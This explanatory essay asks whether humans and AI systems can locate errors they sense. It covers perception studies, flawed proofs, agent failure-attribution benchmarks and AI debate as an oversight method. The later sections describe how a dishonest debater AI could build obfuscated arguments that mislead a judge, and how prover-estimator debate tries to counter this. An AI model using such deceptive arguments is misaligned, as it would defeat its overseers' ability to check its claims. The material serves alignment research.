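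First impressions also seem to contain information that careful examination misses. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, found no correlation between the ratings 19 radiologists gave cancers after a glimpse and the ratings they gave the same cases under normal conditions. In a second experiment, adding the average glimpse rating of 53 radiologists to the output of an AI cancer detector raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.88. That experiment included only 20 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

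### Sensing a change without seeing it

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about everyday vision. Rensink (2004), in *Visual Sensing Without Seeing*, showed 40 people two alternating photographs that were identical except for one difference. A brief blank between the photographs made the difference hard to spot. The viewers pressed a key when they felt that something was changing, and again when they could see what it was.

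Twelve of the 40 participants sometimes sensed a change before they saw it, by 2.35 seconds on average. This happened on about one trial in six. They also reported a change on 17% of the trials that had none. Their sensitivity (d′) for sensing was at least 2.1, well above guessing.

Simons and colleagues (2005) replied in *Visual sensing is seeing* that these people may simply have been cautious. A viewer might press the key on first suspecting a change, wait 1.28 seconds for it to come round again, and then press again to confirm. Rensink had counted any gap of at least one second between presses as sensing. According to Howe and Webb, when Simons and colleagues repeated the experiment and raised the minimum to 1.5 seconds, more than 80% of the people who had seemed to sense changes no longer qualified. However, one extra look doesn't easily explain the 17 gaps in Rensink's data that lasted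 five seconds or more.

Howe and Webb showed each photograph only once, so people could not look back to check. In each trial, ten people saw two portraits of the same woman and said whether anything had changed. If they said yes, they chose from nine possibilities, such as her hat, glasses or lipstick. Out of 100 pairs with a change, they noticed an average of 73 changes and correctly named 60. That left 13 they noticed but could not name, compared with 8.7 expected from lucky guesses.

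The excess of 4.3 is statistically significant but small, and it could include partial identifications. A viewer who mistook a change of eyeliner for a change of eye shadow would count as having noticed a change without identifying it.

Other evidence suggests that identifying a change takes more attention than noticing one. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* describes an experiment that used colour to show people which items were most likely to change. These cues helped them a lot to identify changes of shape, but only a little to detect that something had changed.

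### Knowing that a proof is wrong

Mathematicians sometimes reject a proof before they have found the bad step. The simplest reason for doing so is that its conclusion is false, as in this well-known example:

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

The last line alone shows that the proof contains an error, and here the error is also easy to locate. If a and b are both 1, lines 1 to 4 are true but line 5 becomes 2 = 1, so the mistake is in the step from line 4 to line 5. That step divides both sides by a − b, which is zero.

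A proof with a true conclusion can also be wrong because it proves too much: the same reasoning would establish something false. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. When n is 2, there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². If a supposed proof would also work for n = 2, it must contain an error, even though the theorem is true. A mathematician could then look for the error by setting a = 3, b = 4, c = 5 and n = 2 and checking each line until one is false, but she has to understand each line well enough to test it.

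In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. Before anyone had located an error, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the million-dollar prize if the proof was right. Other researchers soon noticed that the same argument seemed to show that XORSAT, a problem computers can solve quickly, was also hard. Within days Neil Immerman, an expert on the kind of logic the proof used, identified specific errors.

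Aaronson had already published a list of warning signs, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), to help readers decide which papers to ignore. One sign is that the approach seems to give a much stronger result that may be false. Another is that the approach conflicts with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions. A third is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson compares this to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for 20 minutes and says you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you know you haven't crossed an ocean.

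Some of these signs are much better evidence than others. A proof that would establish something false is certainly wrong, whereas weak-looking techniques only make an error likely. Aaronson's list also includes failing to use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics, which is evidence about the author rather than the argument. It is unclear how often mathematicians' suspicions are right, because people remember the famous cases and rarely count the others.

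Mathematicians can also fail to sense a real error. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, many experts believed it. That summer Nick Katz, one of the referees, worked through the manuscript line by line and asked Wiles about anything he couldn't follow. One of his questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help.

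### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both studied expert intuition, Kahneman focusing on its errors and Klein on its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had ample opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

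One of Klein's best-known cases, from his book *Sources of Power* (1998), shows how useful it can be to sense a problem even without locating it. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. Their water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, which saved the crew because the floor collapsed soon afterwards. He hadn't known that the main fire was in the basement beneath them.

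Firefighters usually find out quickly whether they have judged a fire correctly. Kahneman and Klein were much more sceptical about the intuitions of people who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts, because those environments offer few reliable cues. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel sure of their intuitions in fields where they have no skill.

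Radiologists appear to meet the first condition, but their feedback is incomplete. Kahneman notes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that they learn little about the diseases they fail to detect. A radiologist who clears a woman's mammogram may never hear that she developed cancer two years later, so he has little chance to learn what early images of missed cancers have in common. Mathematics is extremely regular, since a step either follows or doesn't, but mathematicians get feedback only on the errors that somebody finds.

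Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Detecting errors and locating them could be two such parts, because learning each requires different feedback. Someone who learns only whether each case turned out badly, as an AI's overseer might, could get better at detecting errors without ever practicing locating them.

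## Can AI systems find the errors they detect?

AI systems can often tell that a piece of work has gone wrong, but are much worse at finding where. In 2026, researchers gave leading models the records of long failed tasks. The models usually named the right part of the system, but even the best of them found the exact step in only 39% of cases.

### Earlier results: stating a flaw

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured a similar gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using language models far weaker than today's. They trained each model to summarise part of a text, give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had flaws, and write a critique stating a flaw. Each model could therefore draw on the same knowledge for its verdicts and its critiques.

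To compare a model's verdicts with its critiques, Saunders and colleagues had it write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person rated how serious each criticism was, and they chose the answer with the milder one. If verdicts lead to better choices than critiques do, the model is responding to signs of flaws that its critiques leave out. They call the difference in performance between the two methods the discriminator–critique gap.

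Verdicts did better on summaries and on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on a reading test. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, but their verdicts improved too, and the gap stayed about the same size. Critiques showed no clear trend of catching up with verdicts.

A gap can arise even when a model has found no specific flaw to mention. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tended to be poor, which would make its verdict useful. The comparison also slightly favoured critiques, because a model could suggest a flaw it had little confidence in and leave the person to reject it.

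### Earlier results: locating a mistake

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested locating and correcting mistakes separately. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for simple puzzles, such as sorting words or keeping track of shuffled objects. Each solution has a label showing where its first mistake is, if it has one.

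In one task, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step. The word reappeared in the final list, which was correct, so checking only the answer would have missed the mistake.

People without special expertise labelled four of the five kinds of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none in at most 52.9% of solutions. It reached that score when the researchers asked about each step separately, and scored 39.8% when they asked once about the whole solution. But asking about every step also made models flag more solutions without mistakes, since each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

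GPT-4 wasn't very good at detection either. The researchers used its flags to predict whether each final answer was wrong. On most of the puzzles, this worked only a little better than assuming every answer was wrong, and on one it worked worse.

To test correction, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. It rolled back to the last good step, wrote a new version of the faulty step and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers chose the location at random. PaLM 2 needed the location of the mistake, but not an explanation of what was wrong.

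Knowing the location therefore helped a lot, although most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The new attempts also turned wrong up to 11% of the answers that had been right despite a mistake along the way, so the method can make a model that is usually right less accurate. For the shuffled objects, the researchers calculate that it would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 69% but lower an accuracy of 99% to about 93%.

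### Naming the agent and naming the step

Researchers have more recently studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Several agents may work as a team, with one planning and others searching for information or writing code. If the team gives a wrong answer, its developers need to find where the work went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution.

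The standard test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The teams were trying to answer real-world questions, and each run comes with a log of what every agent did. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 126 of the runs come from teams assembled by software and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and average 52 steps.

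A model taking the test has to find the decisive error in a failed run. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged and letting the later ones adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total applying this definition to the logs. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the final labels depend partly on judgement.

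The test scores a model separately on naming the responsible agent and on naming the decisive step. A developer who knows the agent can replace it or rewrite its instructions, but she needs to know the step to return to just before the error and try again.

The agent is also easier to guess than the step, because the long runs involve about six agents on average and each may act many times. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues gave GPT-4o their full logs, it identified the right agent in 60% of the long runs but the right step in only 7%.

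The best methods in Zhang and colleagues' original tests named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing. Every run in the benchmark is a known failure, so these scores measure how well a model locates an error, not whether it would have detected the failure by itself.

### How well leading models do

By October 2026, newer models scored much higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could find the decisive error without any special search method.

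| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

On the long runs, Claude Opus 5 was the best at naming the agent, but Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly better at naming the step. That difference means very little, because the percentages imply that the test included only 28 long runs and that Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of them and Opus 5 in ten. Opus 5's score of 36% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 54%.

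Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long runs, but in 13 of those 23 it blamed the agent for the wrong step. The gap between finding the agent and finding the step is too large to be an accident of the small sample. More capable models have come out since and may do better.

### Do models contain answers they don't give?

Zheng and colleagues also studied the activations of seven small models, which had 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Activations are the internal numbers a model produces as it reads text. The researchers recorded them at the end of each step of a failed run and trained a linear probe on runs in which the decisive step was already labelled. The probe is a formula that scores a step by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. On new runs, the researchers took the highest-scoring step as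 the probe's prediction.

They compared the probes with three ways of asking the models for the answer. The table gives the range of scores across the seven models.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model (best of three ways) | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe of its activations | 37–48% | 18–29% |

For every model, the probe found the faulty step more often than the model's answers did. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The result shows that the activations contain information about the error's location that doesn't reach the answer. But the probe had labelled examples to learn from and the model did not, so the result doesn't show that the model has worked out which step is at fault.

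The probe may have learned partly what decisive errors in this benchmark tend to look like. For instance, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that choosing the longest step gives the right answer in 19.5% of long runs, which is better than any of the seven small models did when asked. But length can't explain the whole result, since the same rule finds only about 19% of the decisive steps in short runs, where the probes found at least 37%.

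How researchers question a model also affects how often it finds the error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. When asked simple questions, it found the faulty step in at most 17% of short runs and 16% of long ones. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model proposed possible errors, investigated them and then gave a verdict, raised this to 40% and 22%. These rates were close to those of a probe of the same model, which scored 44% and 21%.

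The best evidence that models can use this hidden information comes from another experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They identified the parts of each model that attended most to the decisive step in labelled runs. Then, as the model answered questions about new runs, they pushed its output towards the step those parts attended to most. For all seven models, this technique, which they call grafting, did better than all three ways of asking. It found the decisive step in 11% to 29% of long runs.

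The researchers probed only small models, so it is unclear whether leading models have a similar gap. When asked, the best leading model found 52% of the decisive steps on short runs and 39% on long ones, compared with 48% and 29% for the best probe.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

Models often misidentify the step where an error was made because the error can become visible much later. A conventional program may stop with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can keep running. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

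Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the origin of an error from its exposure, the point where it becomes visible. One of their examples is a chain of reasoning about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes, into which the researchers had inserted an error:

- Step 2 makes a claim about the cause of the disease without enough support.
- Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the role of genes and the immune system.
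- Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". This is plainly wrong, because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin.

One method checked whether each step followed from the earlier ones. It located the error at step 5, but the error began in step 2. Rewriting step 5 would remove the obvious mistake but leave the unsupported claim in step 2. A model that retried from step 4 would also start from that claim.

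Wang and colleagues therefore check whether each step follows from what comes before it and supports what comes after it. When a step passes one check and fails the other, their method examines that part of the reasoning in smaller pieces. It then lists the steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each one and tests whether the inconsistency disappears.

They compared this with a method that checks only whether each step follows from the earlier ones, using arithmetic puzzles of increasing size.

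| Size of puzzle | Score when checking backwards only | Score when checking both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 94% |
| 6 | 72% | 80% |
| 8 | 47% | 57% |

Both methods get much worse as the puzzles get longer, but the benefit of checking both ways grows, because an error has more room to spread before it shows. Checking both ways can also cause more false alarms. On medical reasoning, with one of the models tested, it raised the share of first errors located from 28% to 40% but lowered the share of sound reasoning accepted from 82% to 71%.

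### What newer search methods add

Other researchers have built search methods that trace an agent's failure back to its origin. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a language model work out how the task should go before it looks at the individual steps. The model then identifies suspicious steps and works out how they affect one another. It drops a step if a later one corrected its effects or if nothing used its output. For the few that remain, it judges whether fixing the step would have led to the right answer by reasoning about the run, without running the task again.

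*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with the information the team needed. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. DeFA followed the information from step to step and traced the wrong answer to step 16.

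Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed SOAP, which learns from failed runs without labels showing where they went wrong, though it uses some labelled runs to choose its settings. It looks for steps whose activations differ from the usual patterns, then passes some of the suspicion about later steps back to the earlier steps that the model attended to while processing them. Passing suspicion back raised the score from 39% to 48% on short runs but made almost no difference on long ones.

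The table compares the methods on Who&When. The last column averages each method's scores on short and long runs, weighted by how many of each the benchmark contains, except for DeFA, whose score already covers all 184 runs.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right step, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5.6 Terra directly | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.8 directly | 46% | 39% | 44% |
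| FALAT, using MiniMax 2.5 | 46% | 26% | 40% |
| SOAP, using Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | 43% |
| DeFA, using GLM-5.2 | Not given | Not given | 53% |

Differences of a few points mean little here, partly because the tests used different selections of runs. The search methods clearly improve the models they use. GLM-5.2 found the step in 53% of runs when it used DeFA, but in only 18% when Deng and colleagues showed it the whole log and asked for the answer. But leading models do about as well without search as most of these methods do. None of the three papers tests its method on the leading models in the table, so it is unclear how much search would improve their results.

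DeFA's main advantage is precision. With GLM-5.2, asking about the whole log gave an answer within three steps of the decisive error in 69% of runs, compared with 72% for DeFA. Three steps is a generous margin, since most of the runs have ten steps or fewer, but the result still suggests that models often find the right area and then choose the wrong step within it.

DeFA has a similar difficulty. Its list of suspected steps included the decisive one in 83% of runs, but its final choice was right in only 53%. When it had the same suspects but not the information about how errors had spread between them, its accuracy fell to 40%. A method therefore has to find suspicious steps and also work out which of them caused the others.

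The kind of error matters too. In Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, researchers insert the errors deliberately. Simple questioning already finds about 70% of them, and DeFA finds 76% to 80%. High scores on inserted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method will find the mistakes agents make on their own.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's reports on failed spreadsheet tasks to improve the written instructions that agents follow. On new tasks, the agents were 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate than when an existing method had analysed the failures. This is evidence that better diagnosis leads to better correction, although it comes only from spreadsheet tasks.

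Long runs remain difficult for all these methods. Using GLM-5.2, DeFA found the decisive step in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17% of runs with 33 to 130. Even the approximate location is hard to find. FALAT came within five steps of the decisive error in at most 53% of the long runs, and SOAP's list of the five most suspicious steps, using Qwen3.5-9B, included the decisive step in 51%.

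## What if the flaw lies in an argument too long to check?

When an argument is too long for an overseer to check in full, she can have a second AI search it for flaws, then judge only the step that the AI objects to. This fails if the second AI can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step either. A newer method counts that doubt against the argument even when the AI can't identify the bad step, but it also rejects some sound arguments.

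*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic method. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The judge can be much less capable than the debaters because she only has to settle the point they end up disputing. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper says has to be tested in each setting.

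One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the systems, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, Bob, the other system, objects to the upper half, which has only 10. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks the part with the wrong count. After a few more rounds, she is claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 7 × 13. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds.

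This is the same halving search that Git uses to find a faulty change, with Bob choosing which half to keep. In an early test, a simple program judged handwritten digits from only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also cites some positive signs from later experiments with language models. But Bob has to know which half is wrong. In the original theory he always would, because both debaters had unlimited computing power, which real systems lack.

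### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their collaborators described the "obfuscated arguments problem". A dishonest debater can build an argument whose conclusion both sides know is false, but neither side can find the flawed step.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. A computer can show that such a number isn't prime without finding a factor. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the 64 doesn't directly show that the factors are 7 and 13. A stronger version of this test, called Miller–Rabin, takes a fraction of a second to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime.

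Now suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors up to that point. She picks a number X within this range and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of them is false. But to tell which one, he has to know whether the smaller factor is above or below X. If he could answer that every time Alice split the range, he would find the factor in about 1,000 rounds. Finding the flaw in her argument is therefore about as hard as factoring the number. If Bob guesses instead, a single wrong guess leaves him disputing a true claim.

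### Can anyone factor RSA-2048?

The example depends on RSA-2048 being hard to factor. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, nobody was known to have factored it as of 1 December 2026. The record was RSA-896, which has 270 digits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring that number with Anthropic's AI model Claude on 19 September. By the site's estimate, factoring RSA-2048 by the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work.

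Someone may already have a better method. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say whether RSA, which relies on numbers like these, was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the weakness is probably in a different system, elliptic curves, and that RSA might be fine for now. US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

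If factoring becomes easy, this example will stop working, but Alice can use any other question that neither debater can answer. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. If A is true, claim 2 is the false one, because F is false. Alice can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, of which only one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

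### Why "one of your steps is wrong" doesn't settle it

Bob can still tell the judge that one of Alice's steps must be wrong, but he could say the same about a sound argument. Suppose Alice has given a correct argument with 1,024 steps, and Bob lies that it contains a mistake he can't find. The judge checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong, which is also what she would find 95% of the time if he were telling the truth.

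In the RSA example, Bob could challenge Alice by multiplying two large primes, keeping them secret and asking her which part of the range contains a factor of the product. If she can't answer, her claims about RSA-2048 deserve no trust, since she could make them about any number that is hard to factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores such challenges, in which Bob plants an answer that only he knows. They work for some types of problem but not for others. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA argument itself to fool anyone for long, and were more worried about arguments in ordinary language.

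Their team had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had gotten at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters gave evasive answers or changed what their words meant partway through. The researchers changed the rules to counter these tricks. For example, they let a debater ask an opponent's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, what a statement meant.

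They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, including problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step.

An honest expert might still sense that something is wrong. Barnes gave the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but a debater can't easily justify it to a judge who lacks that experience. An overseer with good intuition would have the same difficulty convincing others.

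These debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often AI systems would. The team didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics, and might have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Other debate researchers think that most later experiments were too weak to detect the problem.

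### Writing out every step

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks that step. If a step is false, Bob can find it by checking each one in turn.

An argument explained in full can be too long to check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and explaining each one to a human takes another 1,000 steps. The full version has a million steps. Alice could write far less by giving only the 1,000 AI-level steps, having Bob choose one, and expanding that one, for a total of 2,000. But if Bob doesn't know which step is false, Alice has to expand them all, which brings the total back to about a million.

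### Letting Bob give odds instead

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the shorter version but give Bob an easier job. In their method, prover-estimator debate, he doesn't have to find the false step. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
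2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice said, she gains points in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
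5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's last probability was from the human's verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She also gets some points at the start if her answer agrees with a random draw based on Bob's first probability, so she gets none of these points if he is certain she is wrong.

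Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into four parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these four claims is false, but not which. He can express his doubt precisely without locating the flaw by giving the original claim no chance of being true and each smaller claim a 75% chance. These probabilities are consistent because he also says that exactly one of the four smaller claims must be false.

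To gain points, Alice has to find a claim on which Bob's estimate is wrong. Suppose she picks one at random and says that 75% is too low. If someone could then check it, she would be right three times out of four and gain 0.25 points, and wrong once in four and lose 0.75. Her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

She can do better only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is, and Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

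Bob can't win by doubting everything. If the number is prime, all four smaller claims are true. Whenever he gives one of them a 75% chance, Alice can say that this is too low and gain 0.25 points. In ordinary debate, Bob loses nothing by raising a false alarm as long as nobody can disprove it, but here he loses points.

### Which true arguments does it reject?

Bob can doubt an argument at less risk by spreading his doubt over many small claims. If Alice splits a claim into four parts and keeps splitting each part the same way, she has 1,024 small claims after five rounds. If all of them have to be true, Bob can reject the whole argument while giving each claim only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Even if the argument is sound, Alice gains very little by showing that one of these small doubts was unjustified.

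The method therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

In one of their examples, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, so the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning this conclusion would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if each step in a proof with 1,000 essential steps independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof would almost certainly contain an error.

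Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Suppose each of five rounds splits a claim into ten, and only one of the final claims is false. An opponent who picked claims at random would find it in about one debate in 100,000. With a ρ of 4, training needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal. If every smaller claim is essential, ρ is 10 and the number returns to about 100,000.

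Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument made of claims she can answer, she can do well against any Bob. If she is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can beat her on average, whether or not her argument is stable. However, the method rejects a true conclusion if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument, because it can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one.

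The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the first version's main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one smaller claim is true given the answers to others. The new definition uses the overall probability of each claim. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the six authors, found and fixed the mistake.

### How far does this solve the problem?

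In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat a false argument by doubting it, even if nobody can locate the flaw, but this doesn't repair the argument. When Bob wins, the overseer knows not to rely on Alice's argument, but doesn't know which step was false or whether a better argument would support the same conclusion. Over many debates, training should push Alice towards stable arguments, since those win. That would improve later answers without anyone finding the flaws in earlier ones.

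Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their method mitigates the obfuscated arguments problem, but they list several limits. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. It also relies on human verdicts at the end, and errors that people make consistently remain an open problem.

The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train him. It constructs him using the correct answers, which would take far too much computing power to obtain. The bound on Bob's size grows more than eightfold with every extra claim in a split, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time. The paper recommends experiments with language models but doesn't report any.

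Barnes, commenting on the first version, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views of the problem. She had always thought the difficulty was telling sound long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many true conclusions too. Barnes doesn't think the new method solves the examples her team originally described. One reply was that it should still change the views of many people, who may not have realised that a judge can safely reject obfuscated arguments and that the threat is to how much she can accept.

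The disagreement depends largely on how often a true conclusion has a stable argument behind it. Barnes thinks exceptions are easy to construct but may be rare in practice. The drug example suggests that conclusions drawn from many separate pieces of evidence often have stable arguments. Long mathematical proofs are often not stable, but a computer can check every step of them.

### When a computer can check every step

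Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. Each step has to follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier results by fixed rules. If a step doesn't, Lean reports an error at a particular line and usually shows what remains to be proved there.

In the false proof that 2 = 1, for example, Lean would report an error at the step that divides by a − b, because its rule for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. The computer checks the whole proof, so a reader doesn't need to sense that anything is wrong, and the proof's length matters much less.

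In their work on debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lean with showing that Irving's understanding of earlier versions of their proof was incomplete. They also suggest combining the two approaches, using Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

A failed check shows where a proof stops working, but not always what to correct. The step may be false, or it may be true but missing some detail. As with AI agents, the mistake may also come much earlier, such as in a wrong definition that Lean accepted. Someone still has to decide whether to change the proof, the definition or the theorem.

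Even after a proof passes the check, people still have to judge whether the theorem means what they think it means. Suppose an AI writes a sorting program and proves in Lean that its output is always in order. The proof may be flawless, but a program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that theorem. Lean would report no error, because the mistake is in the theorem itself, which doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

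## If the overseer cannot find the cause, who or what can?

An overseer who senses a problem but can't find its cause can report it to people who know the system better, a practice factories rely on every day. She can also ask another AI to investigate, since AI investigators can find some of the faults that developers have hidden in test models. Or she can use her verdicts to train the system, which can correct it without anyone learning what was wrong. All three methods are less dependable when no person can check the diagnosis.

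### Reporting the problem to someone else

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, which lights a lamp on a signboard. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "the supervisor rushes to the station indicated on the signboard" and helps to correct the problem. Meanwhile, the line keeps moving to a fixed position and stops there only if the problem remains. This gives the supervisor some time and keeps the stations in step with one another if the line stops.

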